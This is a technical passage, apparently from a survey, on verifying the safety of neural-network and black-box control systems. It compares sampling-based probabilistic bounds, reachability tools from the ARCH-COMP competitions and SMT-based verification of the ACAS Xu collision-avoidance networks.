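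Lin and Bansal's final inequality nevertheless has exactly the form of the holdout bound, which is valid for a random count. The flaw is therefore in the derivation, and their safety levels remain valid for any set chosen before the test. Correcting the conformal argument with a union bound would also have changed the results little. In one example, they found 731 unsafe runs among 3,684,118. With β = 10⁻¹⁶, the holdout method bounds the unsafe fraction at 0.0265%, and the corrected conformal argument bounds it at 0.0280%.

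They also used the counts to choose among many nested candidate sets, which strictly requires a separate union bound. Their β is small enough to allow for this, since even with a million candidates the total confidence error would be only 10⁻¹⁰.

### When conformal prediction and scenario optimisation agree

Consider a scenario problem in which the ellipse keeps its centre and proportions and only its size is free. The verifier discards the r highest scores and puts the boundary through the highest remaining one. That is the score of rank N − r, which is also what conformal prediction selects if the verifier chooses that rank. O'Sullivan and colleagues prove that the guarantees then coincide as well. The probability that the region's violation probability exceeds ε is exactly

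Σ C(N,i) εⁱ(1 − ε)^(N−i), with i running from 0 to r,

provided that r is fixed in advance and no two scores are equal. *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (2026) extends the connection to more general procedures that discard samples, and describes this contribution as mainly one of interpretation.

In the 2026 comparison, Dietrich and colleagues state a similar theorem, that the two methods return the same region for matched values of the sample size N, ε and β. But their matching conditions have no usable solution. The usual conformal rank discards about ε(N + 1) − 1 scores, while their approximate scenario formula discards εN − √(2εN·ln(1/β)). Setting the two equal requires √(2εN·ln(1/β)) = 1 − ε. For β = 10⁻⁹, εN would then be less than 0.025 and the number of discarded scores would be about −0.98.

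The usual conformal rank is designed for average coverage, so it cannot match a scenario bound that allows coverage to fall short only with probability one in a billion. The two methods are equivalent if the verifier raises the conformal rank to the one the scenario bound gives.

Their numerical example shows the same thing. With 72,347 runs and ε = 5%, the scenario program discards 3,231 scores and the conformal rule discards 3,616. The two ellipses are nearly identical, each about 2.6 smaller in area than the original's 19.5 or so. But with 1,047 runs, the scenario program discards 6 scores and reduces the area by 0.2, while the conformal rule discards 51 and reduces it by 3.2.

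These last two ellipses have different guarantees. The scenario ellipse has a violation probability of at most 5%, with a confidence error of one in a billion. The conformal ellipse's violation probability exceeds 5% for about 46% of calibration sets, and its bound at the scenario ellipse's confidence level is about 10%. The count of 6 discards comes from the approximate formula and is lower than necessary, since the exact inequality allows 15.

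### Choosing a method

The 2026 comparison recommends the holdout method for a tight bound with few assumptions, and scenario optimisation when the same set of samples must supply both the region and its guarantee. Conformal prediction can repair a poor initial region. If the user wants a PAC bound on the repaired region, Dietrich and colleagues recommend the scenario program with one free variable because it needs fewer samples. This is true only when conformal prediction uses its usual rank. If the rank is raised, both methods need the same number of samples.

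The case for the holdout method is stronger when the region is not convex. The scenario formula above then no longer applies, and a variant called wait-and-judge has to count, after the fit, how many samples determine the region. It does so by removing each sample in turn and solving the problem again. In 2025, Dietrich and colleagues gave both methods 3,000 runs and β = 10⁻⁹:

| System | Wait-and-judge | Holdout, 1,500 runs to fit and 1,500 to test |
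|---|---|---|
| Duffing oscillator | 3.5%, about 22 minutes | 1.8%, 10 to 15 seconds |
| Quadrotor with six state variables | 5.1%, about 5.5 hours | 2.6%, 35 to 50 seconds |

The result depends on how the runs are split between fitting and testing. For the oscillator, a region fitted to only ten endpoints was much too small, and its bound was 78%. With 2,990 runs for fitting and ten for testing, the bound was 87%, the highest that ten tests can give at this confidence, even with no violations.

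The holdout method also works for more complicated regions, such as those built from Christoffel functions. For a point z, let v(z) be the list of all products of its coordinates up to a chosen degree, and let G be the average of v·vᵀ over the sampled endpoints. The function κ(z) = v(z)ᵀG⁻¹v(z) is low where endpoints are dense and grows quickly away from them. The estimate is the region where κ stays below a threshold. With degree one it is an ellipse, and higher degrees can fit curved or separated clusters. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (Liu, Tabbara and colleagues, 2026) cites work that sets the threshold by conformal prediction. The certificate still concerns only probability. How far the region extends beyond the true reachable set depends on the system and cannot be determined from the sampled endpoints.

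### A missing corner

Suppose a delivery robot's final position is uniformly distributed over a 10 m by 10 m square, and a parked van touches one corner. An estimate that leaves out a right triangle with 3 m legs at that corner omits 4.5 m², so it contains 95.5% of the probability. It satisfies ε = 5% but excludes every position in which the robot could hit the van.

The coverage statement is still true, and it is useful because it bounds the probability of ending near the van at 4.5%. But it is misleading if an engineer reads the region as a map of where the robot can go. The Hausdorff distance measures how accurate such a map is. It is the largest distance from a point in either set to the nearest point in the other, which here is 3/√2, or about 2.1 m.

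The distance could be much larger. If the robot turned into a side street in 1% of runs, an estimate could omit the whole street and still have a violation probability of only 1%.

More state variables make the problem worse. In two dimensions, a ball containing 5% of a larger ball's volume has 22% of its radius. This rises to 61% in six dimensions and 79% in 13, the number of state variables in the F-16 model. Even if ε is one in a million, the missing ball in 13 dimensions could have 35% of the full radius.

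### Bounds on how fast trajectories separate

Turning endpoints into a map requires a bound on how far apart two runs can end if they start close together. Let the state follow ẋ = F(x), and suppose F has a Lipschitz constant L, meaning that F(x) and F(y) differ by at most L times the distance between x and y. Two trajectories then separate at a rate of at most L times their current distance, so after a time T their distance is at most e^(LT) times the initial one.

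This supports a statement about all starting states. If we simulate the system from enough points that every allowed starting state is within h of one of them, then balls of radius e^(LT)·h around the endpoints together contain the entire reachable set. With L = 1 per second and T = 5 seconds, the factor e^(LT) is about 148, so a spacing of h = 1 cm gives balls with a radius of about 1.5 m.

The method is unusable for the Duffing oscillator. The constant is already about 2 near the oscillator's starting position, so the factor over 100 time units is at least e²⁰⁰, or roughly 10⁸⁷.

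Samples alone cannot verify L. The largest separation rate among the simulated pairs is only a lower bound on it, because other pairs may separate faster. Liu and colleagues add that upper bounds for neural networks can take a lot of computation or be far too large.

DryVR, a 2017 verification tool for automotive systems, learns the sensitivity from simulations. It uses a discrepancy function, which bounds the distance between two trajectories in terms of their initial distance and the elapsed time. A common form is K·e^(γt) times the initial distance. Taking logarithms reduces learning K and γ to finding a straight line above all the observed separations. A learned γ can be much smaller than L, or even negative if the controller pulls trajectories together, so a few simulations may cover a large set.

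Samples cannot confirm the assumption that the learned function holds for every pair of trajectories. For example, a car might steer left around an obstacle if it starts slightly left of centre, and right otherwise. Two trajectories that start a millimetre apart can then end several metres apart, but few random pairs that start so close together will fall on opposite sides of the dividing line. Xue and colleagues raise this objection to PAC learning of discrepancy functions. The learned function is probably right for most of the data, but unless it is valid everywhere, this does not establish how likely the system is to be safe.

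Wu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Convex Computations for Controlled Safety Invariant Sets of Black-box Discrete-time Dynamical Systems*, do not need a Lipschitz constant because they settle for a weaker guarantee. They use scenario optimisation to find a set from which most states, measured by volume, can stay inside for one more step. If the scenario bound is 1% and the set fills half of the state space, at least 98% of its states can do so. They suggest applying the guarantee again at each step. But after one step the states are no longer spread evenly over the set, and the dynamics may move them towards the exceptional 2%. Samples of single steps from evenly spread states cannot rule this out.

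### How many runs a map needs

In July 2026, Liu and colleagues calculated how many samples are necessary to recover a reachable set to within a Hausdorff distance r. They assume a Lipschitz constant L, an initial set without thin spikes, and a sampling density that is nowhere too low. With n state variables and an initial set whose volume equals that of a ball of radius R, their lower bound is

N ≥ (e^(LT)·R/r)ⁿ · ln(1/(2β)) / 2^(n+1).

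With fewer independent runs, every possible estimator fails on at least one system in the class with a probability above β.

The proof compares two systems whose reachable sets differ only in a small region. Since the dynamics can stretch distances by a factor of e^(LT), a region of size r at the end may come from one of size r·e^(−LT) at the start. That starting region then occupies only about (r·e^(−LT)/R)ⁿ of the initial volume. If no run starts there, no estimator can distinguish the two systems.

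For LT = 1, R = 1, r = 0.1 and β = 5%, the formula gives these numbers:

| State variables | Runs needed for the map, at least | Runs for a zero-failure test at ε = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 213 | 59 |
| 6 | 7.3 million | 59 |
| 13 | 6 × 10¹⁴ | 59 |

Liu and colleagues also prove an upper bound with the same dependence on r, apart from a logarithm. Its constant is larger by a factor of at least 2^(3n+1), which is 128 for two variables and about 500,000 for six, so the exact number of samples needed remains uncertain. The upper bound guarantees only that the estimate reaches every part of the true set. The estimator must meet a separate condition to keep the estimate from extending too far outside that set.

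Simulated robot arms showed the same trend. With starting states drawn uniformly, halving the Hausdorff error would take about 12 times as many runs for a two-link arm with four state variables and about 65 times as many for a four-link arm with eight, according to the fitted curves. An adversarial search for informative starting states lowered these factors to about 7 and 23. The lower bound does not apply to such searches because their runs are not independent, and the experiments do not settle whether a better search could avoid the exponential growth.

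The verifier chooses the initial set and the sampling distribution and can check the assumptions about both, but L is a property of the unknown system. Dietrich and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2025 when they asked what it would take to remove the probabilities from a sampled guarantee. With a Lipschitz constant, the number of runs needed also grows exponentially with the dimension, and a regular grid gives complete certainty with about as many runs. They therefore consider removing the probabilities rarely worthwhile.

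### Certifying an unknown stochastic system

In a system with random noise, a verifier can ask for a high probability of safety from every starting state. Casablanca, Schön and colleagues (2025), in *LUCID*, present a tool that computes such a bound from observed transitions, each consisting of a state and the state one step later. It searches for a barrier certificate, a function B that is never negative and has three properties:

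- B is at most η on all starting states.
- B is at least 1 on all unsafe states.
- From any state, the expected value of B rises by at most c in one step.

If a run ends after T steps or as soon as it becomes unsafe, the expected value of B at the end is at most η + cT. Because B is at least 1 in unsafe states and never negative elsewhere, the probability of becoming unsafe is also at most η + cT. The system therefore stays safe for T steps with probability at least 1 − (η + cT) from any allowed initial state.

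With known equations, a verifier could calculate the expected values. LUCID estimates them by a form of regression called a conditional mean embedding. It writes B as a sum of sine and cosine waves, which turns the search into a linear program. With 1,000 transitions per system, it produced these bounds:

| System | Steps | Lower bound on safety | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system, one variable | 15 | 93.1% | 1 second |
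| Nonlinear system Barr₂, two variables | 5 | 63.2% | 4.6 minutes |
| Nonlinear system Barr₃, two variables | 5 | 51.6% | 3.3 minutes |
| Overtaking car with a neural controller, three variables | 5 | 53.7% | 94 minutes |

In simulations from selected starting states, the estimated safety probability was roughly 95 to 100%, so the certificates for the last three systems are very conservative. The certificate for the overtaking car allows a failure probability of up to 46% over five steps, which is too high to be acceptable in practice.

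The caution does not make up for errors in the regression. Casablanca and colleagues state that the certificates for these benchmarks hold for the distribution estimated from the data. To cover the true system, the user must set a robustness radius at least as large as the estimation error, and the tool then tightens the condition on c. For Barr₂, with the settings they list, a radius of 0.01 would add at least 0.16 to c. Over five steps, that would lower the bound by at least 80 percentage points, leaving no guarantee.

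The required radius depends on how smooth the unknown dynamics are. That smoothness cannot be determined from the 1,000 transitions, because the data would not show a sharp change between the observed states.

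## Neural controllers verified by computing reachable sets from their weights

A verifier that has the network's weights and the plant's equations can calculate how the system behaves between observed states instead of estimating it from data. White-box reachability tools take a set of initial states and compute a region that contains every state the system can reach from them. The region is an over-approximation, so it may also include states the system never reaches. If it contains no unsafe states, the system is safe whichever initial state in the set it starts from.

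The annual ARCH-COMP competition compares such tools on shared problems. The *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* on neural network control systems covers 12 benchmarks and four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach).

### One control period

A digital controller reads the state at fixed times and holds its command constant in between. Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022), in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*, present the method that CORA uses. It repeats four steps:

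1. Enclose all possible current states in a set.
2. Push this set through the network to get a set that contains every possible command.
3. Combine states and commands, and push them through the plant's differential equation until the next control time.
4. Check every state along the way against the requirement, and start again from the new set.

The tools differ mainly in the shapes they use for these sets. Intervals give each variable a lower and an upper limit, so the set is a box. A zonotope contains all points c + ζ₁g₁ + … + ζₚgₚ, where c is the centre, the g's are fixed vectors and each ζ ranges from −1 to 1. Two variables that depend on the same ζ vary together, which a box cannot represent. CROWN bounds each network output above and below by linear functions of the input.

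A zonotope can be passed through a layer's weights and biases exactly, so the errors come from the activation function, here the rectified linear unit ReLU(z) = max(0, z). An exact calculation is possible for ReLU networks, but with v neurons the result can have 2^v pieces. The unicycle benchmark has 500 neurons, so its exact result could have 2^500 pieces, or about 3 × 10^150.

### A network with two neurons

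Suppose a cart is between 0 and 2 m from the point where it should stop, and a network with two neurons sets its velocity:

u = ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(x).

The cart approaches at 1 m/s when its distance x is more than 1 m, and at x m/s when it is closer. The controller holds each velocity command u for half a second, so the next distance is x + 0.5u. The true range of commands is −1 to 0 m/s, and the true range of the next distance is 0 to 1.5 m.

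With intervals, x − 1 lies between −1 and 1, so the first neuron outputs 0 to 1. The second outputs 0 to 2. Subtracting the second interval from the first gives a command between −2 and 1, and the next distance is between −1 and 2.5 m. The enclosure includes carts that overshoot the stop and carts that back away from it, although neither can happen. A command of −2, for example, would require x to be 2 in the second neuron and at most 1 in the first.

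The error feeds into the next period:

| Control periods | True distance | Interval enclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 2 m | 0 to 2 m |
| 1 | 0 to 1.5 m | −1 to 2.5 m |
| 2 | 0 to 1 m | −2.25 to 3.25 m |
| 3 | 0 to 0.5 m | −3.88 to 4.38 m |

A zonotope method replaces the first neuron with a line and an error bound. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is within 0.25 of 0.5z + 0.25. The command is then −0.5x − 0.25 ± 0.25, and the next distance is 0.75x − 0.125 ± 0.125, or −0.25 to 1.5 m. If the tool passed only the command's range, −1.5 to 0, to the plant's equation, it would get a wider range for the next distance, −0.75 to 2 m, because it would lose the link between the command and x.

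CORA approximates neurons with quadratic functions and stores the results as polynomial zonotopes, which allow products and powers of the ζ's. In this example, the curve 0.25(z + 1)² halves the width of the error band.

CROWN works backwards from the quantity it bounds. On this range, ReLU(z) lies below 0.5(z + 1) and above both 0 and z. For the lowest command, the better lower line is z, which gives (x − 1) − x = −1. For the lowest next distance, the better line is 0, which gives x − 0.5x, and this is never negative. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) explains that forward methods choose each neuron's approximation without considering later layers. CROWN does consider them, which often gives significantly tighter bounds for moderately more computation.

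| Method | Command | Next distance |
|---|---|---|
| True range | −1 to 0 | 0 to 1.5 m |
| Intervals | −2 to 1 | −1 to 2.5 m |
| Zonotope, link to x lost | −1.5 to 0 | −0.75 to 2 m |
| Zonotope, link to x kept | −1.5 to 0 | −0.25 to 1.5 m |
| Quadratic approximation, link kept | −1.25 to 0 | −0.125 to 1.5 m |
| CROWN, applied to each quantity | −1 to 0 | 0 to 1.5 m |

The last row requires treating the network and the plant as a single calculation, an approach that *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes for discrete-time systems. The bounds here are exact only because the network is tiny.

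### From the network to the differential equation

Most plants follow nonlinear differential equations that have no simple solution. CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach enclose the solutions in Taylor models. A Taylor model is a polynomial plus an interval, called the remainder, that covers everything the polynomial omits. Suppose drag slows a cart according to v̇ = −v, and its initial speed is 1 + 0.1s for some s between −1 and 1. At any time t in the first 0.1 seconds, its speed is within 0.0002 of the polynomial (1 + 0.1s)(1 − t + t²/2), so the remainder can be the interval [−0.0002, 0.0002].

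JuliaReach uses zonotopes for the network and Taylor models for the states, so it has to convert between them in every period. The conversion from Taylor model to zonotope, described in *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes* (Schilling, Forets and Guadalupe, 2021), keeps the linear part of the polynomial exactly and encloses the rest in a box. A term such as 0.6s² becomes an error between 0 and 0.6 that no longer depends on s. To lose fewer dependencies, JuliaReach keeps the Taylor model of the states from the previous period and replaces only the commands. Kochdumper and colleagues still consider the lost dependencies JuliaReach's main bottleneck. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which can store the squared term, so it can keep more information about how the commands depend on the states.

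Even without a neural network, repeatedly enclosing sets in simple shapes makes the computed sets grow, which is called the wrapping effect. If a square turns by 45°, the smallest upright square that contains it has sides √2 times as long. A tool that encloses the result in a new upright square after every eighth of a turn multiplies the side length by 16 in one full turn, although the true set stays the same size.

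Splitting the initial set reduces these errors. If the cart's initial range is split at 1 m, interval arithmetic bounds the next distance between −0.5 and 2 m across both halves, instead of between −1 and 2.5 m. But splitting each of n ranges into k parts creates kⁿ separate problems.

The choice of shapes matters, as two older tools show. Verisig turns a network with smooth activation functions into a hybrid automaton (a model that switches between differential equations), adding a state variable for every neuron. For one controller of a cart on a spring, Kochdumper and colleagues list times of 136 seconds for Verisig, 83 for its successor, which uses Taylor models, and 1 for polynomial zonotopes. They took the other tools' times from earlier publications, so differences in hardware may explain part of the gap. NNV uses star sets, another way to represent polytopes, and Schilling and colleagues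 report that it loses dependencies when it switches to a different representation for the plant.

### Results of the 2026 competition

The table leaves out VerticalCAS, an aircraft collision avoidance system. A number alone is the time in seconds a tool needed to verify the full initial set. A dash means the report lists no result.

| Benchmark (state variables) | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
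|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control (6) | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| Cart on a spring, ReLU (4) | 9.0 | 2.9 | – | 66 |
| Cart on a spring, tanh (4) | 2.4 | 5.9 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Cart on a spring, sigmoid (4) | 4.7 | 7.1 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Unicycle (4) | 8.0 | 10.5 | – | 7.1 |
| Single pendulum (2) | 4.1 | 0.65 | falsified | 4.1 |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" (4) | unknown | 67 | – | 825 |
| Double pendulum, "more robust" (4) | falsified | falsified | – | falsified |
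| Airplane (12) | falsified | falsified | – | falsified |
| Attitude control (6) | 5.2 | 3.2 | unclear | 7.2 |
| Quadrotor (12) | 33 | 3,466 | – | smaller set only |
| Spacecraft docking (4) | unknown | – | – | smaller set only |
| Navigation, standard (4) | 412 | 135 | – | not verified |
| Navigation, robust (4) | 2.3 | 22 | 33 | 7.6 |
| Cart-pole (4) | smaller set only | unknown | – | – |

For a "falsified" result, CORA and JuliaReach also enclose the failing run in a reachable set, because numerical simulation has small errors. An "unknown" result does not establish whether the controller is safe, since the enclosure may overlap the unsafe states only because it is too large. *Toward AI Trustworthiness* (2026) describes the same three possible results for α,β-CROWN, the network verifier that CROWN-Reach extends.

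The "more robust" double pendulum controller fails and the "less robust" one passes, but they have to meet different requirements. The first must keep all four state variables between −1.5 and 1.5, while the second is allowed a wider range, from −1.7 to 2, but must stay within it for longer.

Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2024), in *immrax*, built the tool on interval analysis that can run in parallel on graphics processors, which helps to explain its speed. Its competition results also need careful reading, because it assumed that the network updates its command continuously instead of at fixed intervals. The single pendulum's controller fails under this assumption, but the other three tools verified it with updates every 0.05 seconds. Both verdicts can be correct because they concern different systems. For attitude control, the results table marks immrax's result as falsified, but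 the accompanying text describes the benchmark as verified.

On the quadrotor, the positions and velocities start anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4, and the other six variables start at zero. The altitude must settle between 0.94 and 1.06 within five seconds. CORA verified this in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach split the initial set into 1,024 parts and took almost an hour. JuliaReach succeeded only with ranges from −0.004 to 0.004, which are 1% of the original width in each of six dimensions and give a trillionth of the volume.

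### Controllers trained to be verifiable

In the navigation task, a robot must drive around an obstacle and reach a goal after six seconds. The benchmark has two controllers with the same architecture, two hidden layers of 64 neurons. The developers trained one with ordinary reinforcement learning. For the other, each training update used a set of possible states instead of single points, which favours networks whose output changes little when the input does.

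CORA needed 412 seconds for the standard controller and 2.3 seconds for the robust one. CROWN-Reach split the initial set into 640 parts for the standard controller and 25 for the robust one. The difficulty of a proof therefore depends on more than the network's size, and developers can influence it during training.

### Cart-pole and docking

The cart-pole controller must balance a pole on a moving cart. From the eighth to the tenth second, the cart's position and the pole's angle and angular velocity must all stay within 0.001 of zero. CORA verified this only after it cut each of the four initial ranges to 40% of its length, which left 0.4⁴, or about 2.6%, of the original volume.

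The *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* attributes the difficulty to the frequent control steps. The controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so ten seconds contain 500 control periods, compared with 50 for the quadrotor. If each period widened the set by 1%, the set would be 1.6 times as wide after 50 periods and 145 times as wide after 500. The controller may pull the true trajectories together quickly enough to offset this growth, but the enclosure must capture that effect accurately.

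The docking benchmark has only four state variables, the position and velocity of a spacecraft relative to another, and nearly linear dynamics would be too weak a description, since its plant equations are exactly linear. For 40 seconds, the speed must not exceed

0.2 + 2 · 0.001027 · distance,

in metres and seconds. Both position coordinates start between 70 and 106 m and both velocity components between −0.28 and 0.28 m/s. CORA's simulations looked stable, but its reachable set exploded and the result stayed unknown.

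The nonlinear requirement cannot be the only reason nobody has solved this benchmark, although the report attributes the failure to it. An exploding reachable set would also violate a simple speed limit, and JuliaReach proved the same nonlinear requirement in about seven seconds after halving both velocity ranges.

A small safety margin probably contributes. At the corner of the initial set where both coordinates are 70 m and both velocity components are 0.28 m/s, the speed is 0.396 m/s and the limit is 0.403 m/s. An error of 0.007 m/s there would make the proof fail even before the spacecraft moves. Halving the velocity increases the margin to about 0.2 m/s.

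### What "verified" promises

A verified result covers every initial state in the set and every moment up to the time limit. For the unicycle, the set includes all positions in a square with 5 cm sides, all headings in a range of 0.01 radians and all speeds in a range of 0.01 m/s, if the units are metres and seconds. The result involves no distribution, failure level ε or confidence error β. Even a failing region too narrow for any practical sample to hit would prevent the proof.

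The result also holds only if the equations describe the plant exactly or include bounds on every deviation. The airplane benchmark sets the mass, the moments of inertia and gravity all to 1, so a proof would not apply to any real aircraft. Schilling and colleagues also assume that the network computes its command instantly. JuliaReach treats the unicycle's disturbance as an unknown constant, so its proof does not cover a disturbance that changes during the run.

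Most of the initial sets are also small. In attitude control, for example, each variable has a range of only 0.01. The approximation errors grow as the initial set gets larger, but the number of runs needed for a sampling test does not.

The verifier also needs the weights and the equations. *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI* (Song, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) reports that it was hard to collect realistic systems for a public benchmark because companies keep most of their models confidential.

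### GoTube, a statistical competitor

*ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2024) includes a statistical tool, GoTube. Gruenbacher, Lechner and colleagues designed the original version, in *GoTube* (2021), to build a tube that contains, with a probability the user chooses, every trajectory starting in a ball of initial states. That probability was 90% in the competition.

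These are the 2024 times in seconds, all on the same hardware:

| Benchmark | GoTube | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | NNV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 90 | 4.7 | 2.6 | 0.8 | 25 |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" | 5.7 | unknown | 68 | 1,520 | unknown |
| Quadrotor | 7.9 | 215 | 3,465 | smaller set only | unknown |
| Navigation, standard | 5.0 | unknown | 130 | not verified | unknown |
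| Cart-pole | 40 | smaller set only | unknown | – | unknown |
| Spacecraft docking | smaller set only | unknown | – | smaller set only | unknown |

GoTube was the only tool to verify the cart-pole for the full initial set. Its developers say it avoids the wrapping effect because it does not carry approximation errors from one time step to the next. GoTube's verdict agreed with every definite verdict from another tool on the same problem.

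Manzanas Lopez and colleagues call GoTube's results impressive but warn that a comparison with the other four tools may not be fair. At 90% confidence, a controller that violates its requirement could still pass with up to 10% probability. GoTube also computes its tube only at certain time steps, so in the navigation task it could miss a collision that happens between steps.

The 90% is the confidence that a claim holds for all initial states, not just most of them, so it also depends on how well the tool bounds the trajectories between its samples.

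GoTube did not take part in 2025 or 2026. NNV was still among the five tools in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025), but not among the four in 2026. Those four verified and falsified essentially the same problems in both years. The main change was speed. For example, JuliaReach's time for the double pendulum fell from 40 minutes to 14.

### A sampling test for the docking problem

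The zero-failure test could give a useful answer where CORA produced none. The benchmark does not specify a distribution, so the verifier has to choose one, such as the uniform distribution over the initial set. If 2,995 random runs all stay below the speed limit, then with 95% confidence at most 0.1% of such runs exceed it. The test can handle the nonlinear requirement because it only has to evaluate that requirement along each trajectory. It can also handle the narrow margin if the simulator is accurate enough.

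But the test could not show that the spacecraft is safe from every initial state, and the states whose safety is most in doubt are rare. Suppose the controller fails only when both position coordinates are in the lowest tenth of their range and each velocity component is in the top or bottom tenth of its range. These states make up 0.1² × 0.2² = 0.04% of the initial set. A sample of 2,995 runs would miss them all about 30% of the time.

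A verifier can combine the two methods. JuliaReach's proof covers a quarter of the initial set, so all 2,995 runs can come from the other three quarters. If none fails, the bound for the whole set drops from 0.1% to 0.075%, and the states in the proven quarter have a guarantee that does not depend on sampling.

### The size of the controllers

The competition's controllers have at most 1,000 neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. The docking controller, with two hidden layers of 256 neurons each, has about 68,000 weights and biases, and the quadrotor controller has about 9,300.

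Networks of this size can handle low-level control tasks whose state is a short list of numbers. Networks that drive cars or robots from camera images commonly have millions to billions of parameters, roughly 100 to 100,000 times as many as the docking controller. Their inputs contain thousands of pixels or more, and a proof would also need equations for how the camera image changes as the vehicle moves.

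Tools can analyse some larger networks in isolation, according to the *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*. The closed loop is harder to analyse because errors from the network and the plant feed into each other in every control period. The cart-pole has only four state variables, but the tools that tried its full initial set in 2026 could not handle 500 control periods.

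## Aircraft collision avoidance networks checked with SMT solvers

Set propagation can return "unknown" because its enclosures are too large. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver instead works with the network's exact constraints. It decides whether a combination of logical and arithmetic constraints has a solution. For a ReLU network and a linear requirement, it will eventually either find an input that violates the requirement or prove that none exists. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) made this practical for networks with a few hundred neurons and tested it on a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft.

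### Turning a network into constraints

Each neuron has a value b before the activation function and a value f after it. b is a linear combination of the previous layer's outputs, and f = ReLU(b) means that

(b ≥ 0 and f = b) or (b ≤ 0 and f = 0).

The verifier gives the solver these constraints, along with the allowed inputs and the negation of the requirement. A result of "unsatisfiable" proves that no allowed input violates the requirement. If the result is "satisfiable", the solver also returns an input that violates it.

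The cart with two neurons is small enough to solve by hand. Its distance x from the stopping point is between 0 and 2 m, its velocity command is u = ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(x), and its next distance is x + 0.5u. To check whether it can overshoot the stop in one step, the verifier asks for a solution to

0 ≤ x ≤ 2, f₁ = ReLU(x − 1), f₂ = ReLU(x), x + 0.5(f₁ − f₂) < 0.

Since x is never negative, f₂ = x. This leaves two cases:

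- If x ≤ 1, then f₁ = 0 and the next distance is 0.5x, which is negative only if x < 0.
- If x ≥ 1, then f₁ = x − 1 and the next distance is x − 0.5, which is negative only if x < 0.5.

Both cases contradict the limits on x, so the query is unsatisfiable and the cart cannot overshoot. Interval arithmetic could not prove this, because its lower limit was −1 m.

Suppose the next distance must be at most 1.2 m. The last constraint becomes x + 0.5(f₁ − f₂) > 1.2. The first case requires x > 2.4, which is impossible, but the second requires only x > 1.7. The solver might return x = 1.8, and running the network on this input confirms that the next distance is 1.3 m.

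### How Reluplex delays the splitting

The cart needed two cases because one neuron could be either on or off. Every further undecided neuron can double the number of cases, so 300 neurons can produce 2^300 cases, or about 2 × 10^90. Each case is a linear problem that the standard simplex method solves quickly, but no computer could solve them all.

Reluplex extends the simplex method, which starts with values that break some constraints and repairs them one at a time. Reluplex lets the values break ReLU constraints temporarily too. Katz and colleagues demonstrate this on a network that computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The query asks for an x between 0 and 1 with an output between 0.5 and 1:

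1. Set every variable to 0. The output is too low.
2. Raise the output to 0.5. The output equation then requires f₁ = 0.5.
3. The first neuron's input b₁ is still 0, which does not match f₁. Raise b₁ to 0.5.
4. b₁ equals x, so raise x to 0.5.
5. The second neuron's input is −x, or −0.5, and its output of 0 is already correct.

This solves the query without splitting on either neuron. (The paper describes the network's output as always identical to its input, but this is true only for inputs of zero or more.)

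Reluplex splits on a neuron only after repairing it five times. It also tightens the limits on each variable as it runs, which can determine a neuron's state without a split, as x ≥ 0 did for the cart's second neuron. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the neurons determined the states of all the others.

These techniques do not remove the worst case. Katz and colleagues prove that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, by turning a standard logic problem called 3-SAT into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r", and the problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause. With 1 for true and 0 for false, one neuron can evaluate this clause:

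1 − ReLU(1 − (p + q + (1 − r))).

The result is 1 if the clause holds and 0 otherwise. The results for n clauses add up to n only if all of them hold, and extra neurons keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. An algorithm that verified every ReLU network in polynomial time would therefore solve every 3-SAT problem in polynomial time, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. This does not mean that a typical network is hard to verify.

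### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu tells an unmanned aircraft whether to turn to avoid another aircraft, called the intruder. Its developers stored the decisions in a table of more than 2 GB, which raised concerns that it might not fit in the memory of certified flight hardware. An experimental version replaced the table with 45 neural networks that together need less than 3 MB.

Each network has 300 neurons in six hidden layers. Its five inputs are the distance to the intruder, two angles and two speeds. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to the left and right, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score. The system chooses which network to use based on the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

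Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters. If these were independent draws and none failed, the zero-failure formula would bound the failure probability at two in a million with 95% confidence. Katz and colleagues wanted to exclude errors between the tested points as well, and checked ten requirements:

| Requirement | Networks | Proved | Violated | Timed out | Hours |
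|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | 41 | 0 | 4 | 110 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 | 35 | 0 | 23 |
| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 | 7.8 |
| 4. Intruder ahead, moving away more slowly: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 |
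| 5–10. Consistent advice in particular regions | 1 each | 4 | 1 | 1 | 100 |

The completed queries took about ten days of computing time. The 35 violations of the second requirement were acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advisory. The one violation in the last row was a real discrepancy between a network and the original table, which the developers planned to fix by retraining the network.

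On eight simpler queries with a four-hour limit, the general-purpose SMT solvers Z3 and CVC4 solved none, while Reluplex solved all eight in at most 93 seconds each.

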